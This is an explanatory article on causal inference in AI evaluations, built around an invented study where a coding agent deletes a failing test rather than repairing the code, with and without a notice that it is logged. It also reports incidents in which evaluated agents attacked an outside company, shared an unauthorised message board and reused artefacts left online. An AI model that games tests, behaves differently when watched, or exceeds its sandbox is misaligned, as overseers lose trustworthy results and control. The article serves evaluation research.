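# Limits of Causal Identification in AI Evaluations

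## What it means for an evaluation to identify an effect

An AI evaluation is a test in which researchers run an AI system on a set of tasks and score what it does. Many evaluations only describe the system's behavior, such as the share of problems it solves or the share of harmful requests it refuses. Others make a causal claim that something changed the outcome, for example that a warning made an agent behave better, or that access to a chatbot let novices do a job they would otherwise have failed at. A causal claim rests on a comparison of two settings, and that comparison can go wrong even when both scores are accurate.

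Statisticians and epidemiologists have studied such comparisons for decades under the name of causal inference, and AI researchers have recently been borrowing their vocabulary, including its central term, identification. A study identifies an effect if unlimited data from its design, together with the researchers' stated assumptions, would determine the effect's value. When a study does not identify an effect, increasing its sample size does not solve the problem.

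### Conditions, runs and an invented example

A run is one execution of a system on one task under one condition. A condition is a fully specified setting for a run, including the model, the prompt, the tools, the budget of time or tokens, the environment, and whatever the setting leads the system to believe about its situation. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) notes that each row in a public ranking of AI agents stands for a base model plus its scaffold (the program wrapped around the model), tools, prompt, stopping rule and budget, and that a change in any of these can change the score. Two conditions form a condition pair, and the contrast is the difference in average outcome between them.

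This example and its numbers are invented. A coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run programs, receives a software project with one failing automated test and is told to make the tests pass. It can do this honestly by repairing the code or dishonestly by deleting the failing test. In condition *a*, the prompt includes a notice that the agent's actions are logged. Condition *b* uses the same prompt without the notice. The researchers plan 1,200 runs and randomly assign 600 to each condition. The agent deletes the failing test in 72 of the runs with the notice (12%) and 132 of the runs without it (22%), a difference of −10 percentage points.

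### Two potential outcomes, one of them visible

Each planned run has two values that statisticians call potential outcomes. Y(a) is 1 if the agent would delete the test with the notice and 0 if it would not, and Y(b) is the same score without the notice. The effect of the notice on that run is Y(a) − Y(b). Since the run takes place under only one condition, the researchers can see only one of the two values. Holland (1986) named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*.

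An evaluator can return an agent to its starting state and run it again under a different condition, which a doctor cannot do with a treated patient. But a single pair of runs shows the effect of the condition only if the agent's behavior is otherwise stable from run to run. Holland gives the example of a light switch. Someone who flicks it feels sure of knowing what the room looks like with the switch on and with it off, but that confidence depends on the light being steady. If the light had been going on and off by itself all evening, one flick would be little evidence that the switch controlled it.

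*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate agents' tools and reusable skills, lists three reasons why an agent's runs differ even on a fixed task: the model samples its words at random, the servers are not fully deterministic, and the environment varies. Giving both arms the same random seed does not reliably remove these differences, because the seed may not control the servers or the environment, and two runs that start from different prompts can diverge even if they share the same randomness. However, evaluators can restart an agent and run every task under both conditions many times, which medical researchers can rarely do with patients.

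So researchers aim at an average instead:

$$E[Y(a)] - E[Y(b)]$$

Here E is the average over all the runs in question. The average of the individual effects equals the difference between the two averages. This equality makes experiments possible because some runs can provide information about E[Y(a)] and others about E[Y(b)], and no run has to provide both.

The price is that the individual effects disappear from view. *Causal Inference* (2024), the textbook by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, has a table of twenty members of Zeus's family, ten of whom would die with a heart transplant and ten without. The average effect is zero. Yet the transplant changes the fate of twelve of them: it kills six and saves six. The invented agent study has the same blind spot. Perhaps the notice prevented a deletion in 10% of runs and provoked none. Perhaps it prevented deletions in 22% of runs and provoked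 them in another 12%. Both stories produce shares of 12% and 22%, and no number of runs will separate them. (Repeated runs on one task could show that the notice raises the deletion rate *on that task*. That is an average again, and an experiment can answer it.)

### Why random assignment makes the arms comparable

Assignment is the rule that decides which run gets which condition, and an arm is the set of runs that one condition receives. What the researchers can compute is the average score in each arm. Getting from there to E[Y(a)] takes two steps, with A standing for the condition that a run received:

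$$E[Y \mid A=a] \;=\; E[Y(a) \mid A=a] \;=\; E[Y(a)]$$

The first equality holds because the outcome observed for every run in arm *a* is its Y(a). The second holds if the runs in arm *a* are, on average, like all the planned runs. Randomly shuffling the runs between arms secures the second equality, because neither task difficulty nor server load can then influence which arm a run lands in. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) write in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that systematic differences between the groups vanish in expectation. A single shuffle can still send more of the hard tasks to one arm by chance, and the statistical uncertainty around the result has to allow for this.

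Without random assignment, the second equality can fail badly. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt et al., 2026) describes a router, a program that picks a model for each incoming query. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, a plain comparison of average scores in the logs can make the larger model look worse than the small one, even if every score is correct, because the two averages cover different queries.

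### The assumptions underneath

Comparable arms are one of four assumptions that the derivation needs. Its technical name is exchangeability, or ignorability of assignment.

Another assumption is no interference, which means that a run's outcome depends on its own condition and not on what happens in other runs. In the textbook's example of interference, Hera's new heart upsets Zeus so much that he does not survive his own operation. In the invented study, two agents might share one copy of the project, and the first might remove the failing test before the second reaches it. "The outcome of this run with the notice" would then have no single value, because it would depend on what the other runs did.

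Each condition must also have only one version. A heart transplant by a skilled surgeon and one by a clumsy surgeon are different treatments under one name. Likewise, if the provider updates the model halfway through the study, "with the notice" refers to two conditions. *Causal Inference* allows an exception for versions that all lead to the same outcome, so renaming the prompt file presumably doesn't matter.

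Finally, both conditions must be possible for every unit, a requirement called positivity. A unit is whatever receives a condition, which is a run here and a person in some other studies. Suppose that some of the invented tasks are hosted on a platform that always displays a logging banner. Those tasks can never appear with no notice, so the study has no data on them without one, and an average that includes them relies partly on guesswork.

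Recent work on agents and chatbots relies on much the same assumptions. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) covers experiments that randomise interventions at successive steps of an agent's run. It therefore needs a stronger form of comparability, in which the assignment at each step is independent of what would happen later, given the history so far. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) covers experiments in which researchers assign people to different AI conversations. It assumes no interference and ignorable assignment so that a difference in averages can be interpreted as an effect.

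Data from the experiment usually cannot confirm these assumptions. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) tested whether two language models build more similar programs from a psychological theory written as explicit instructions than from one written as connected prose. Random bits from a public source assigned the formats in 16 blocks, and each stage of the trial made 320 requests to the models. The results did not support the registered hypotheses. The paper states that its data cannot test the assumptions of no interference and one version of each format, so that readers can reject the causal interpretation. The design made these assumptions believable because each request was independent, with no memory of the others, and each format was a frozen template, byte-identical in every block. It seems right to handle untestable assumptions this way in general,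 by designing the experiment so that a violation would be surprising and then stating plainly what must still be taken on trust.

### Identification is one problem and estimation is another

Estimation concerns how close a finite set of runs comes to the value that unlimited runs would give. In the invented study, the standard error of the difference between two independent shares is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{600} + \frac{0.22 \times 0.78}{600}} \approx 0.0215$$

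or about 2.1 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of −10 gives a 95% interval of about −14 to −6 points, *if the runs are independent*. Nothing in this calculation refers to how the runs got their conditions. The formula would give the same interval for a careful experiment and for a hopeless one.

In a variant of the invented study, a colleague assigns tasks to the two arms by hand instead of shuffling them. Half of the available tasks are hard and half are easy. On hard tasks, the agent deletes the test in 30% of runs without the notice and 24% with it. On easy tasks, it does so in 10% of runs without the notice and 4% with it. The true effect is therefore −6 points on both kinds of task. But the colleague's assignment puts hard tasks in 40% of the runs with the notice and 60% of the runs without it. The expected counts are then 72 deletions (12%) with the notice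 and 132 (22%) without, the same as in the original study. Shuffling the same tasks would have given about 14% and 20%.

Now let the colleague buy more runs in the same proportions:

| Runs per arm | Estimate | 95% interval | Does it cover the true −6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | −10 | −14.2 to −5.8 | Barely |
| 2,400 | −10 | −12.1 to −7.9 | No |
| 60,000 | −10 | −10.4 to −9.6 | No |

Quadrupling the number of runs halves the width of the interval but leaves the 4-point error unchanged. As a result, the large study's interval excludes the true value, which the small study's wider interval included.

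König and colleagues split the inference from data to causal effect into two steps. Statistical validity concerns whether the estimate is close to the value the design would converge on with unlimited data, and internal validity concerns whether that value is the causal effect. Frauen and colleagues describe a case in which the scoring prevents identification. If the only judge of a system's answers is a language model that favours long answers, and no unbiased human labels exist, the effect of a design change on real usefulness cannot be identified from the judge's scores, and more judged examples only make the biased estimate more precise. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), which combines logs of ordinary use with a randomised experiment, states that in its setting no quantity of logs identifies the effect without the experiment.

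### Stating the estimand before the data arrive

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study is meant to find. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) is the American edition of a guideline from the ICH, a council that brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry. It distinguishes the estimand from the estimator (the method of calculation) and the estimate (the number that comes out). In the invented study, the estimand is E[Y(a)] − E[Y(b)], the estimator is the difference between the two observed shares, and the estimate is −10 points.

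*The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) divides an estimand into five components. Zhang applies the same five to agents. The last column of the table below shows them for the invented study.

| Attribute | In a drug trial | In an agent evaluation | Logging notice (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The treatment and its alternative | The condition pair, with both conditions fully specified | The same prompt with and without the notice |
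| Population | The patients whom the question concerns | The tasks over which the average runs | Projects with one failing test, from a stated pool |
| Variable | The measurement on each patient | The score of each run | Whether the agent deletes the failing test |
| Intercurrent events | Events after the start that affect a measurement's meaning or existence, such as stopping the drug | Ignoring a tool, or running out of budget | The agent exhausts its budget; the run keeps its score |
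| Summary | The figure that compares the groups | The rule that turns scores into one contrast | Difference in the share of runs with a deletion |

Intercurrent events are the attribute AI researchers most easily forget. Suppose the notice makes the agent more cautious, so that more of its runs hit the budget limit before they finish. One option is to score every run by what the agent actually did, which the guideline calls a treatment policy strategy. Another is to count an unfinished run as a failure, and a third is to ask what the agent would have done with no limit. These options define different effects, which can have different values.

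Dropping the unfinished runs is probably the worst choice, though it seems harmless. According to the FDA text, the subjects who have such an event under one treatment will often not be the ones who would have it under the other. The remaining runs are therefore no longer the two groups that randomization created.

Zhang lists infrastructure failures among the intercurrent events for agents, but the guideline treats data that go missing for administrative reasons as a separate problem for the analysis. A power cut that affects both arms equally looks more like administrative missing data. Zhang's classification fits better if the notice lengthens runs and longer runs crash more often.

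The treatment policy choice also means that the −10 points describe the effect of *putting the notice in the prompt*, whether or not the agent used it. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* similarly notes that a standard chatbot experiment identifies the effect of assignment to a kind of conversation, which is often not what the researchers wanted to know.

Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapted this framework for ranking AI models. Their version has four components: a metric, a scope, a strategy for acquiring data and a way of summarising. It has no separate component for a pair of conditions to compare. That is reasonable for describing a single model's performance, but a causal claim needs to specify both conditions.

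### The correct contrast

Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. The textbook's example is that "the causal effect of aspirin" has no meaning until someone specifies a comparison, such as 150 mg by mouth daily for five years against no aspirin. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) identifies the same problem in the instruction to "estimate the treatment effect", which leaves the comparison, the population and the time point unspecified. An analyst, human or machine, then tends to answer an easier question instead of the one asked, which the paper calls target substitution.

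A study has the correct contrast when it compares the two conditions named in its question. The invented study has the correct contrast for the question "Does this notice, compared with no notice, change how often this agent deletes a failing test?" It doesn't have the correct contrast for the similar-sounding question "Does logging reduce deletions?", because the researchers had to record the agent's actions in both arms to score them, so logging never varied. A correct contrast can still be unsound. The colleague who filled the arms by hand compared the right two conditions and was still wrong by 4 points.

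A reader who has to judge such a comparison can save effort by taking the checks in this order, because a mismatch at the top makes the rest irrelevant to the question at hand:

1. Write down the pair in the question and the pair in the study, and see whether they match.
2. Look for the five attributes of the estimand, with a date before the data.
3. Find out how runs or people got their conditions.
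4. Look for ways in which one run could affect another.
5. Compare how often each arm had an opportunity for the behaviour.
6. Ask whether the evaluator, meaning whoever or whatever scores the runs, errs at the same rate in both arms.
7. Check how the scores became one number, and only then read the interval.
8. Ask whether the conditions and scores stand for the concepts in the claim.
9. If the claim concerns another pair, find the stated premise that links it to this one.

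## Assigning conditions to runs and people

In the invented study, the agent deleted the failing test in 12% of runs with the logging notice and 22% of runs without it. A notice that does nothing can produce the same figures. Suppose that, with or without the notice, the agent deletes the test in 30% of runs on hard tasks and 6% of runs on easy ones. The task file happens to list most of the hard tasks first, and the researchers' script fills the silent arm (the runs without the notice) before it starts on the notice arm. These numbers are invented, like the rest of the example:

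| Arm | Hard runs | Deletions | Easy runs | Deletions | All deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 400 | 120 (30%) | 200 | 12 (6%) | 132 of 600 (22%) |
| Notice | 150 | 45 (30%) | 450 | 27 (6%) | 72 of 600 (12%) |

The whole difference of 10 points comes from the task mix. Statisticians call this confounding: a third factor, here difficulty, affects the outcome and also differs between the arms. Anyone who recorded the difficulty of each task can repair the estimate afterwards by giving both arms the same mix. The 1,200 runs include 550 on hard tasks and 650 on easy ones, so the corrected share in each arm is

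$$\frac{550 \times 0.30 + 650 \times 0.06}{1200} = 0.17$$

and the contrast is zero. But this repair only works for features that someone recorded. If nobody had labelled the tasks, the researchers would have only the last column of the table.

Random assignment doesn't need the labels. A simple shuffle would put about 275 hard runs in each arm, typically off by eight or nine, which would move the contrast by about 0.7 points. The split in the table is more than fourteen standard deviations from even, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Counting the hard runs in each arm is an easy way to check whether the shuffling code ran.

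Stratified randomisation removes the small leftover imbalance as well. The researchers sort the runs into hard and easy, then split each group randomly and evenly between the two arms. Each arm gets exactly 275 hard runs and 325 easy ones. The expected number of deletions in each arm is 82.5 + 19.5 = 102, or 17% of runs, so the imbalance no longer creates a false effect.

### What researchers can randomise

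Randomising individual runs is simplest. If the condition is built into the task, such as a project with a monitoring program already installed, it may be easier to randomise whole tasks and give every run on a task the same condition. Researchers can also randomise people, or the tasks within each person's workload, as the research organisation METR did in a trial with software developers.

The wording of the notice and the order of the runs are worth randomising too. If every notice run uses the same wording, the contrast applies only to that wording. If each notice run draws one of ten wordings at random, the contrast is an average over the ten, so no single odd phrase determines the result. Randomising the order keeps the notice from always coming first or last.

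The number of independent random draws limits how much researchers can learn from an experiment, however many runs follow each draw. If they toss a coin once a day for ten days to choose the condition for all 120 of that day's runs, they have ten draws. An unusual day affects all 120 runs in the same direction, so a confidence interval calculated as if the 1,200 runs were independent is too narrow.

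Panossian's trial of explicit instructions against connected prose randomized the order of conditions within 16 blocks. Each block had two slots, and each slot held ten requests, one for every combination of two models and five theories. One random bit per block decided which slot received the instructions, and the other slot received the prose. The bits came from a broadcast by a public randomness service run by NIST, the US standards agency. Panossian sealed the plan before the broadcast existed, so nobody could keep drawing until a convenient split appeared.

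The analysis covered all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible results of the same 16 draws and counted how many would have given a contrast at least as large as the observed one if the format made no difference anywhere. This test treats the trial as 16 observations rather than 320, and it is valid even if the ten requests in a slot are not independent of one another.

### Pairing on the same task or seed

Running every task once under each condition gives both arms an identical task mix. Confounding by task then becomes impossible, even through features that nobody thought to record. Pairing can also reduce noise, because the variance of the difference within a pair is

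$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_a - Y_b) = \mathrm{Var}(Y_a) + \mathrm{Var}(Y_b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_a, Y_b)$$

Here Y_a and Y_b are the scores of the two runs. The covariance is positive when a task that tempts the agent under one condition also tempts it under the other.

Pairing helps more when tasks differ more in how often they lead to a deletion. With deletion rates of 30% and 6%, the correlation between two runs on the same task is only about 0.10, so with 600 pairs, pairing would reduce the standard error only from about 2.2 points to 2.1. If instead 17% of the tasks always led to a deletion and the rest never did, both runs in each pair would agree, and pairing would remove the noise entirely. Real tasks presumably lie between these cases, and a pilot with a few repeated runs per task would show where.

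Paired runs can still differ in other ways. If the run with the notice always comes second, the effect of the notice can't be separated from the effect of running later. Tossing a coin to set the order within each pair fixes this.

A shared random seed is a second kind of pairing. The seed determines the random numbers that a program uses to pick the model's words, so two runs with the same seed may share some random variation. If they do, the covariance rises and the interval narrows. If they don't, for the reasons that Zhang gives, researchers lose only the precision they hoped to gain, provided that they estimate the error from the observed pairs instead of assuming that the seeds worked. Sharing seeds doesn't remove the confounding that arises when one arm has harder tasks. It's better to draw a new seed for each pair than to use one for the whole study, because a single seed gives an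 average over only one stream of random numbers, and another stream might give a different answer.

### Drift when the arms run at different times

Suppose the researchers run the silent arm in one week and the notice arm in the next, on the same tasks. Between the two weeks, the provider updates the model, and the update alone lowers the deletion rate from 22% to 12%. The researchers estimate an effect of −10 points, although the notice again did nothing. Pairing runs by task does not remove this error, because the two runs in each pair used different versions of the model. If the researchers had run the two arms in random order over both weeks, each arm would have had about half of its runs before the update, and both would have had deletion rates near 17%.

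For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts on uplift studies, which measure how access to an AI system changes what people can do. One expert had been planning a cybersecurity study when the model, still offered under the same name, began to refuse more requests. The provider had updated it, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

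Paskov and colleagues distinguish changes that reach only some participants from changes that reach everyone at once. If participants get different versions at the same time, the treatment no longer has one meaning, and the comparison is in doubt. When a change reaches everyone at once, the comparison can still be sound, but the result describes access to a changing system over that period. Similarly, the mixed-order version of the invented study makes a fair comparison but averages over two models, and the effect of the notice on either model could be quite different from the average.

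The most direct remedy is to request a fixed, dated version of the model, as Panossian did with both models in that trial. However, the servers, the tools and the websites an agent visits can still change under the same version name. So it seems sensible to also run the conditions in random order, and to save the date, version and server of each run wherever the provider reveals them. Reusing last quarter's runs as the silent arm saves money but completely gives up the protection of random order.

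### The condition assigned and the condition received

So far the notice has been in the prompt, so the agent always receives it. In another invented variant, the researchers put the notice in a file in the project folder. Deletions again occur in 12% of the notice runs and 22% of the silent runs, but the agent opens the file in only 360 of the 600 notice runs (60%). The difference of −10 percentage points is the effect of assignment, which here means placing the file in the folder. Trial statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect, and random assignment is enough to identify it.

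Comparing runs in which the agent opened the file with runs in which it did not doesn't isolate the effect of reading the notice, because the agent chose whether to open the file. Suppose the agent deleted the test in 6 of the 360 runs in which it opened the file (1.7%) and in 66 of the 240 in which it did not (27.5%). Part of this 26-point gap may exist because an agent that looks around the folder before it starts is also more likely to repair the code honestly.

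Randomisation offers a way around this. About 60% of the silent runs would presumably have opened the file too, if it had been there. The effect of assignment is therefore a weighted average over two kinds of run:

$$-10 = 0.6 \times (\text{effect on runs that would open the file}) + 0.4 \times (\text{effect on the rest})$$

If an unread notice does nothing, the second term is zero and the effect on runs that would open the file is −10/0.6, or about −17 points. The counts give the same estimate. Of the 132 deletions in the silent arm, about 66 should belong to the 240 runs that would have ignored the file. That leaves 66 among the 360 that would have opened it, or 18.3%, and the notice cut this rate to 1.7%.

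Statisticians call this quantity the complier average causal effect. It needs more than random assignment:

- An unread notice must do nothing. This could easily be false, because an agent that lists the folder and sees a file called "logging-notice" may get the message without opening it. If merely seeing the name lowered deletions by 5 points in the other 240 runs, the effect among readers would be (−10 + 0.4 × 5)/0.6, or about −13 points.
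- Nobody in the silent arm may receive the notice. That is true here because the file didn't exist in that arm. In other studies, some controls get the treatment elsewhere. The divisor is then the difference between the two arms' rates of use, and researchers must also assume that nobody does the opposite of whatever they are told.

The result also covers only the runs that would open the file. Dividing by 0.6 scales the interval as well as the estimate, so an interval of about −14 to −6 points widens to about −24 to −10. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for trials with people, makes the effect of assignment the main analysis and the complier effect a check on it. This order seems right because the complier effect relies so heavily on unverified assumptions.

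The same guidelines suggest defining compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned AI tool for more than 80% of tasks. Such a threshold makes the complier calculation harder to defend, because someone who used the tool for 79% of tasks would count as a non-complier, and the calculation would assume the tool had no effect on that person.

When the treatment is a conversation, people assigned to the same condition can receive different treatments even if everyone complies. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* gives the example of a researcher who assigns a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange down and has a fairly civil conversation, while the troll answers with an insult and has a vicious one. Their characters shaped the conversations they had and probably their opinions as well, so comparing people by how rude their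 actual conversations were would bring back the confounding that random assignment had removed.

### Checking that a model noticed and believed a cue

An agent may open a file that says its actions are logged without taking in the notice, or may read the notice and treat it as boilerplate. Researchers can separately check whether the notice reached the model, whether the model took account of it, and whether the model acted as if it were true. The run's records establish only the first. For the second, researchers can look for references to logging in the agent's written reasoning, but the notice may have influenced the agent even if its reasoning never mentions logging.

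Belief is harder to check. One method is to ask the agent in both arms whether anyone is recording its actions. The question could alter the agent's behaviour, so researchers should ask it in a copy of the run or after the run has ended. Suppose the agent answers yes in 90% of the notice runs and 50% of the silent runs (invented numbers again). The notice then raised the share of yes answers by 40 percentage points rather than 100, because the agent often expected logging anyway. A stated belief is still only output, and the wording of the question can make a yes more or less likely.

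These checks are most valuable when the main contrast is close to zero. If the agent answered the question the same way in both arms, the study probably never created the difference it was meant to test. Researchers should report the checks for whole arms and keep every run in the main analysis. Dropping the notice runs that failed the check would leave a selected group in that arm, and researchers cannot tell which silent runs to drop to match.

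### Trials with people

Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies, 15 of them randomised, with their experts. Most were small, with a median of 110 participants and a range from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000. Chance imbalances are much larger at this size. If half of 110 people have used AI a lot, a plain shuffle will typically leave the two arms about 10 percentage points apart in their share of experienced users. In the invented study, the arms typically differ by about 3 points in their share of hard tasks.

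Experience matters because a complete novice may get little out of a chatbot. The experts' suggestions include recruiting people by skill, training everyone beforehand, stratifying the randomisation by prior experience, and adjusting for skill in the analysis. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly recommends measuring AI skill and subject expertise before randomisation. For trials with fewer than 500 people, it recommends randomising in blocks within each level, which keeps the arms nearly equal in size at every level.

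Controls can also break the rules. One expert pointed out that a patient in the control arm of a drug trial probably can't get the drug, whereas a participant in an internet-only arm may easily be able to open a chatbot. (Participants helping one another is a separate problem, called interference.) Some experts proposed monitoring the controls and removing those who cheat. Others proposed an amnesty after the study, so that people could admit to cheating without penalty and researchers could exclude their data. An amnesty is a good way to measure cheating, but excluding the people who cheated is riskier. They may be the ones who were struggling, in which case removing them would make the control arm look more capable than it was.

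Participants know whether they have been given a chatbot, whereas a patient who takes a placebo doesn't know that it is one. Participants in the control group may become discouraged, or work harder to prove they can manage without the chatbot. The effect of assignment includes these reactions, and randomisation can't separate them from the help the chatbot gives.

Neither source is strong evidence about how often these problems occur. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts, of whom 16 took part, and only one of the 16 worked for an AI company. The guidelines have not yet been piloted or systematically reviewed by other researchers, according to their text, so nobody knows whether following them improves trials.

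### A randomised trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial large enough to show most of these issues in practice. The researchers randomised 153 people with little laboratory experience, 77 to the internet plus chatbots and 76 to the internet alone. Participants worked on biology tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Four people in the chatbot arm (5.2%) and five in the internet arm (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks.

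An independent statistician made the draw separately for the morning and afternoon sessions, using the same public randomness service as Panossian, and the study staff had no access to the list. The researchers stratified by session because the arms worked in separate rooms, and each room had to have enough places. They did not stratify by experience with AI. Instead, they gave everybody four hours of training with chatbots before the draw. The arms were well balanced overall, but twelve people in the chatbot arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, against three in the internet arm. A test across all levels of education found no significant imbalance, so chance is a reasonable explanation. Simple random assignment of 153 people will usually leave a difference like this on some characteristic.

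The treatment changed during the trial because participants in the chatbot arm could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as they came out in August. The whole arm gained access at the same time, so the comparison remains fair, but it estimates the effect of access to a changing set of models rather than to any single model.

Reported adherence was high. The researchers blocked chatbots on the internet arm's devices and network, and only 4 of its 76 members reported using AI for the study, in at most a quarter of the sessions. Excluding these four changed no conclusion. In the chatbot arm, two people withdrew within 48 hours without using the tools. If "use" means any use at all, the arms differed by about 92 percentage points, and the complier calculation would change a difference of −1.4 points to −1.5. These figures are only partly reassuring, because the controls reported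 their own behaviour and "any use" includes people in the chatbot arm who barely used the tools. Use in that arm ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

Twenty-five people stopped early or attended fewer than 35 sessions. Hong and colleagues kept all of them in the main analysis, in the arms to which the draw had sent them, and ran a second analysis with only the 64 people in each arm who stayed. On the main sequence, the choice made no material difference. On growing cells, one of the individual tasks, it did:

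| Analysis | Chatbot arm | Internet arm | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone randomised | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Those who stayed | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The second analysis is significant at the usual 0.05 level, but randomisation did not create the groups it compares. Similar numbers left each arm (13 and 12), but their reasons for leaving could differ, so the remaining groups may not be comparable. If the controls who find the work hardest drop out, AI's apparent benefit would normally shrink, because the remaining controls are more skilled and score higher. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes this case but concludes that the dropout inflates the apparent benefit. The benefit would look too large if the people who struggled most left the chatbot arm instead.

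Runs can drop out as well. When a request times out, or a model returns something the scoring program can't read, the researchers' script may silently retry. If the notice lengthens the agent's runs, and long runs fail more often, the retries replace long runs with short ones mainly in the notice arm. Panossian ruled this out in advance by allowing one request per planned sample, with no repair or replacement of invalid answers. All 320 requests returned valid programs, so no samples were lost. A study with more failures would have to keep the failed runs in their assigned arms and score them by a rule chosen beforehand.

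## When one run changes another

Random assignment decides which runs get the notice, but it doesn't prevent interference, in which one run's condition or actions change another run's outcome. Two potential outcomes per run are then too few, so Owusu and Avila Márquez (2026), in *Causal Identification under Interference*, write each outcome as a function of the whole list of assignments:

$$Y_i(d_1, \dots, d_N) = Y_i(d_i, \mathbf{d}_{-i})$$

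Here d_i is the condition of run *i*, and **d**₋ᵢ lists the conditions of all the other runs. In the hypothetical study of 1,200 runs, each run could in principle have 2¹²⁰⁰ potential outcomes instead of two.

### Four effects instead of one

Epidemiologists ran into this problem with vaccines, because vaccinating one person can also protect the people nearby. Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined four effects for such cases. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that their definitions assume partial interference, meaning people can affect others in their own group but nobody outside it.

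The definitions are for a two-stage trial, in which researchers first randomise whole groups to a policy, such as vaccinating half the members or none, and then randomise individuals within each group. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* writes each person's outcome as a function of two variables, that person's own vaccination and the vaccinations of everyone else in the group. Varying one or both gives the four effects.

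An invented version of the agent study shows how they differ. Several runs share each workspace, a folder they can all read and edit. In some workspaces, a random half of the runs get the logging notice, and in the others none do. Agents that get the notice mention it in a shared notes file, which makes the silent runs (those without the notice) in the same workspace more careful. In the mixed workspaces, the agent deletes the failing test in 12% of notice runs and 18% of silent runs. In the workspaces with no notices, it does so in 22% of runs. Ȳ(a; ½) is the average outcome of notice runs in workspaces where half the runs get the notice, and the other symbols follow the same pattern.

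| Effect | What it compares | In symbols | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Notice runs and silent runs in mixed workspaces | Ȳ(a; ½) − Ȳ(b; ½) | 12 − 18 = −6 |
| Indirect | Silent runs in mixed workspaces and silent runs in workspaces with no notices | Ȳ(b; ½) − Ȳ(b; 0) | 18 − 22 = −4 |
| Total | Notice runs in mixed workspaces and silent runs in workspaces with no notices | Ȳ(a; ½) − Ȳ(b; 0) | 12 − 22 = −10 |
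| Overall | All runs in mixed workspaces and all runs in workspaces with no notices | Ȳ(½) − Ȳ(0) | 15 − 22 = −7 |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. A study with only mixed workspaces would find an effect of −6 points and would not detect the other −4.

Researchers have run trials like this with people. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes a trial in Honduras that randomised villages to a dosage, meaning a share of households to treat, and then randomised households within each village. The researchers assumed that households could influence others only in their own village. This let them estimate a spillover effect on untreated households as well as the effects on treated ones.

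### How separate runs become connected

Runs in an AI evaluation can affect one another in several ways:

- They may use the same files, databases, accounts or web services, so that one run finds what another left behind.
- Agents may send each other messages or post them where other agents will look.
- An agent's stored memory may carry notes from one run into the next.
- Researchers may test both conditions in one chat session, where the model sees its earlier answers while it writes the later ones.
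- In a training experiment, all the examples under study may go into the same model.
- One person may take part in both arms. A developer who learns a trick from an AI tool on Monday can use it on Tuesday's task without the tool. A grader who has just seen several flagrant deletions may become more lenient about a mild one.

Evaluation runs in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) can still affect one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200, each in a separate sandbox. The full report that Greenblatt summarises, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes an unauthorised message board that the agents shared, so they can't be counted as 1,200 independent trials.

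The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar connection between runs in an evaluation of 122 runs the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left accounts and other artefacts on the public internet, and later agents found and used them. Both evaluations involved capable agents with some route to the outside world, so they don't show how often one run affects another in more closed tests.

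### A false effect from one leftover script

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the logging notice does nothing. In isolation, the agent deletes the failing test in 12% of runs under either condition. The researchers give each arm one workspace and run its 600 runs there one after another. At some point an agent in the silent workspace writes a script that removes failing tests, and leaves it in the folder. Half of the silent runs find the script, and in those runs the deletion rate rises to 32%. The silent arm's rate is then

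$$0.5 \times 12\% + 0.5 \times 32\% = 22\%$$

The notice arm stays at 12%, so the researchers find a difference of −10 points. The usual formula gives the same 95% interval as before, about −14 to −6.

But the difference comes from one event in one folder. If the researchers repeated the whole study, the script might appear in the notice workspace instead. Suppose each workspace has a 50% chance of getting such a script, and half the runs in a workspace that has one use it. A quarter of studies would then find a difference of about −10 points, another quarter about +10, and the rest about zero. The standard deviation across studies is about 7 points, compared with the 2 points given by the formula. In about half of these studies, the researchers would conclude that the notice has a clear effect when it has no effect.

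In a comparison of the arms, the 1,200 runs count as only two independent observations, one for each workspace. Showing that the scripts turn up equally often in both arms would require more workspaces, rather than more runs in the same two.

Some common measures of reliability also assume that runs don't affect each other. The agent benchmark τ-bench, for example, defines passᵏ as the probability that *k* independent attempts all succeed. If one attempt leaves behind a script that helps the next, researchers can still calculate passᵏ, but it no longer measures that probability.

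### A real effect that shrinks

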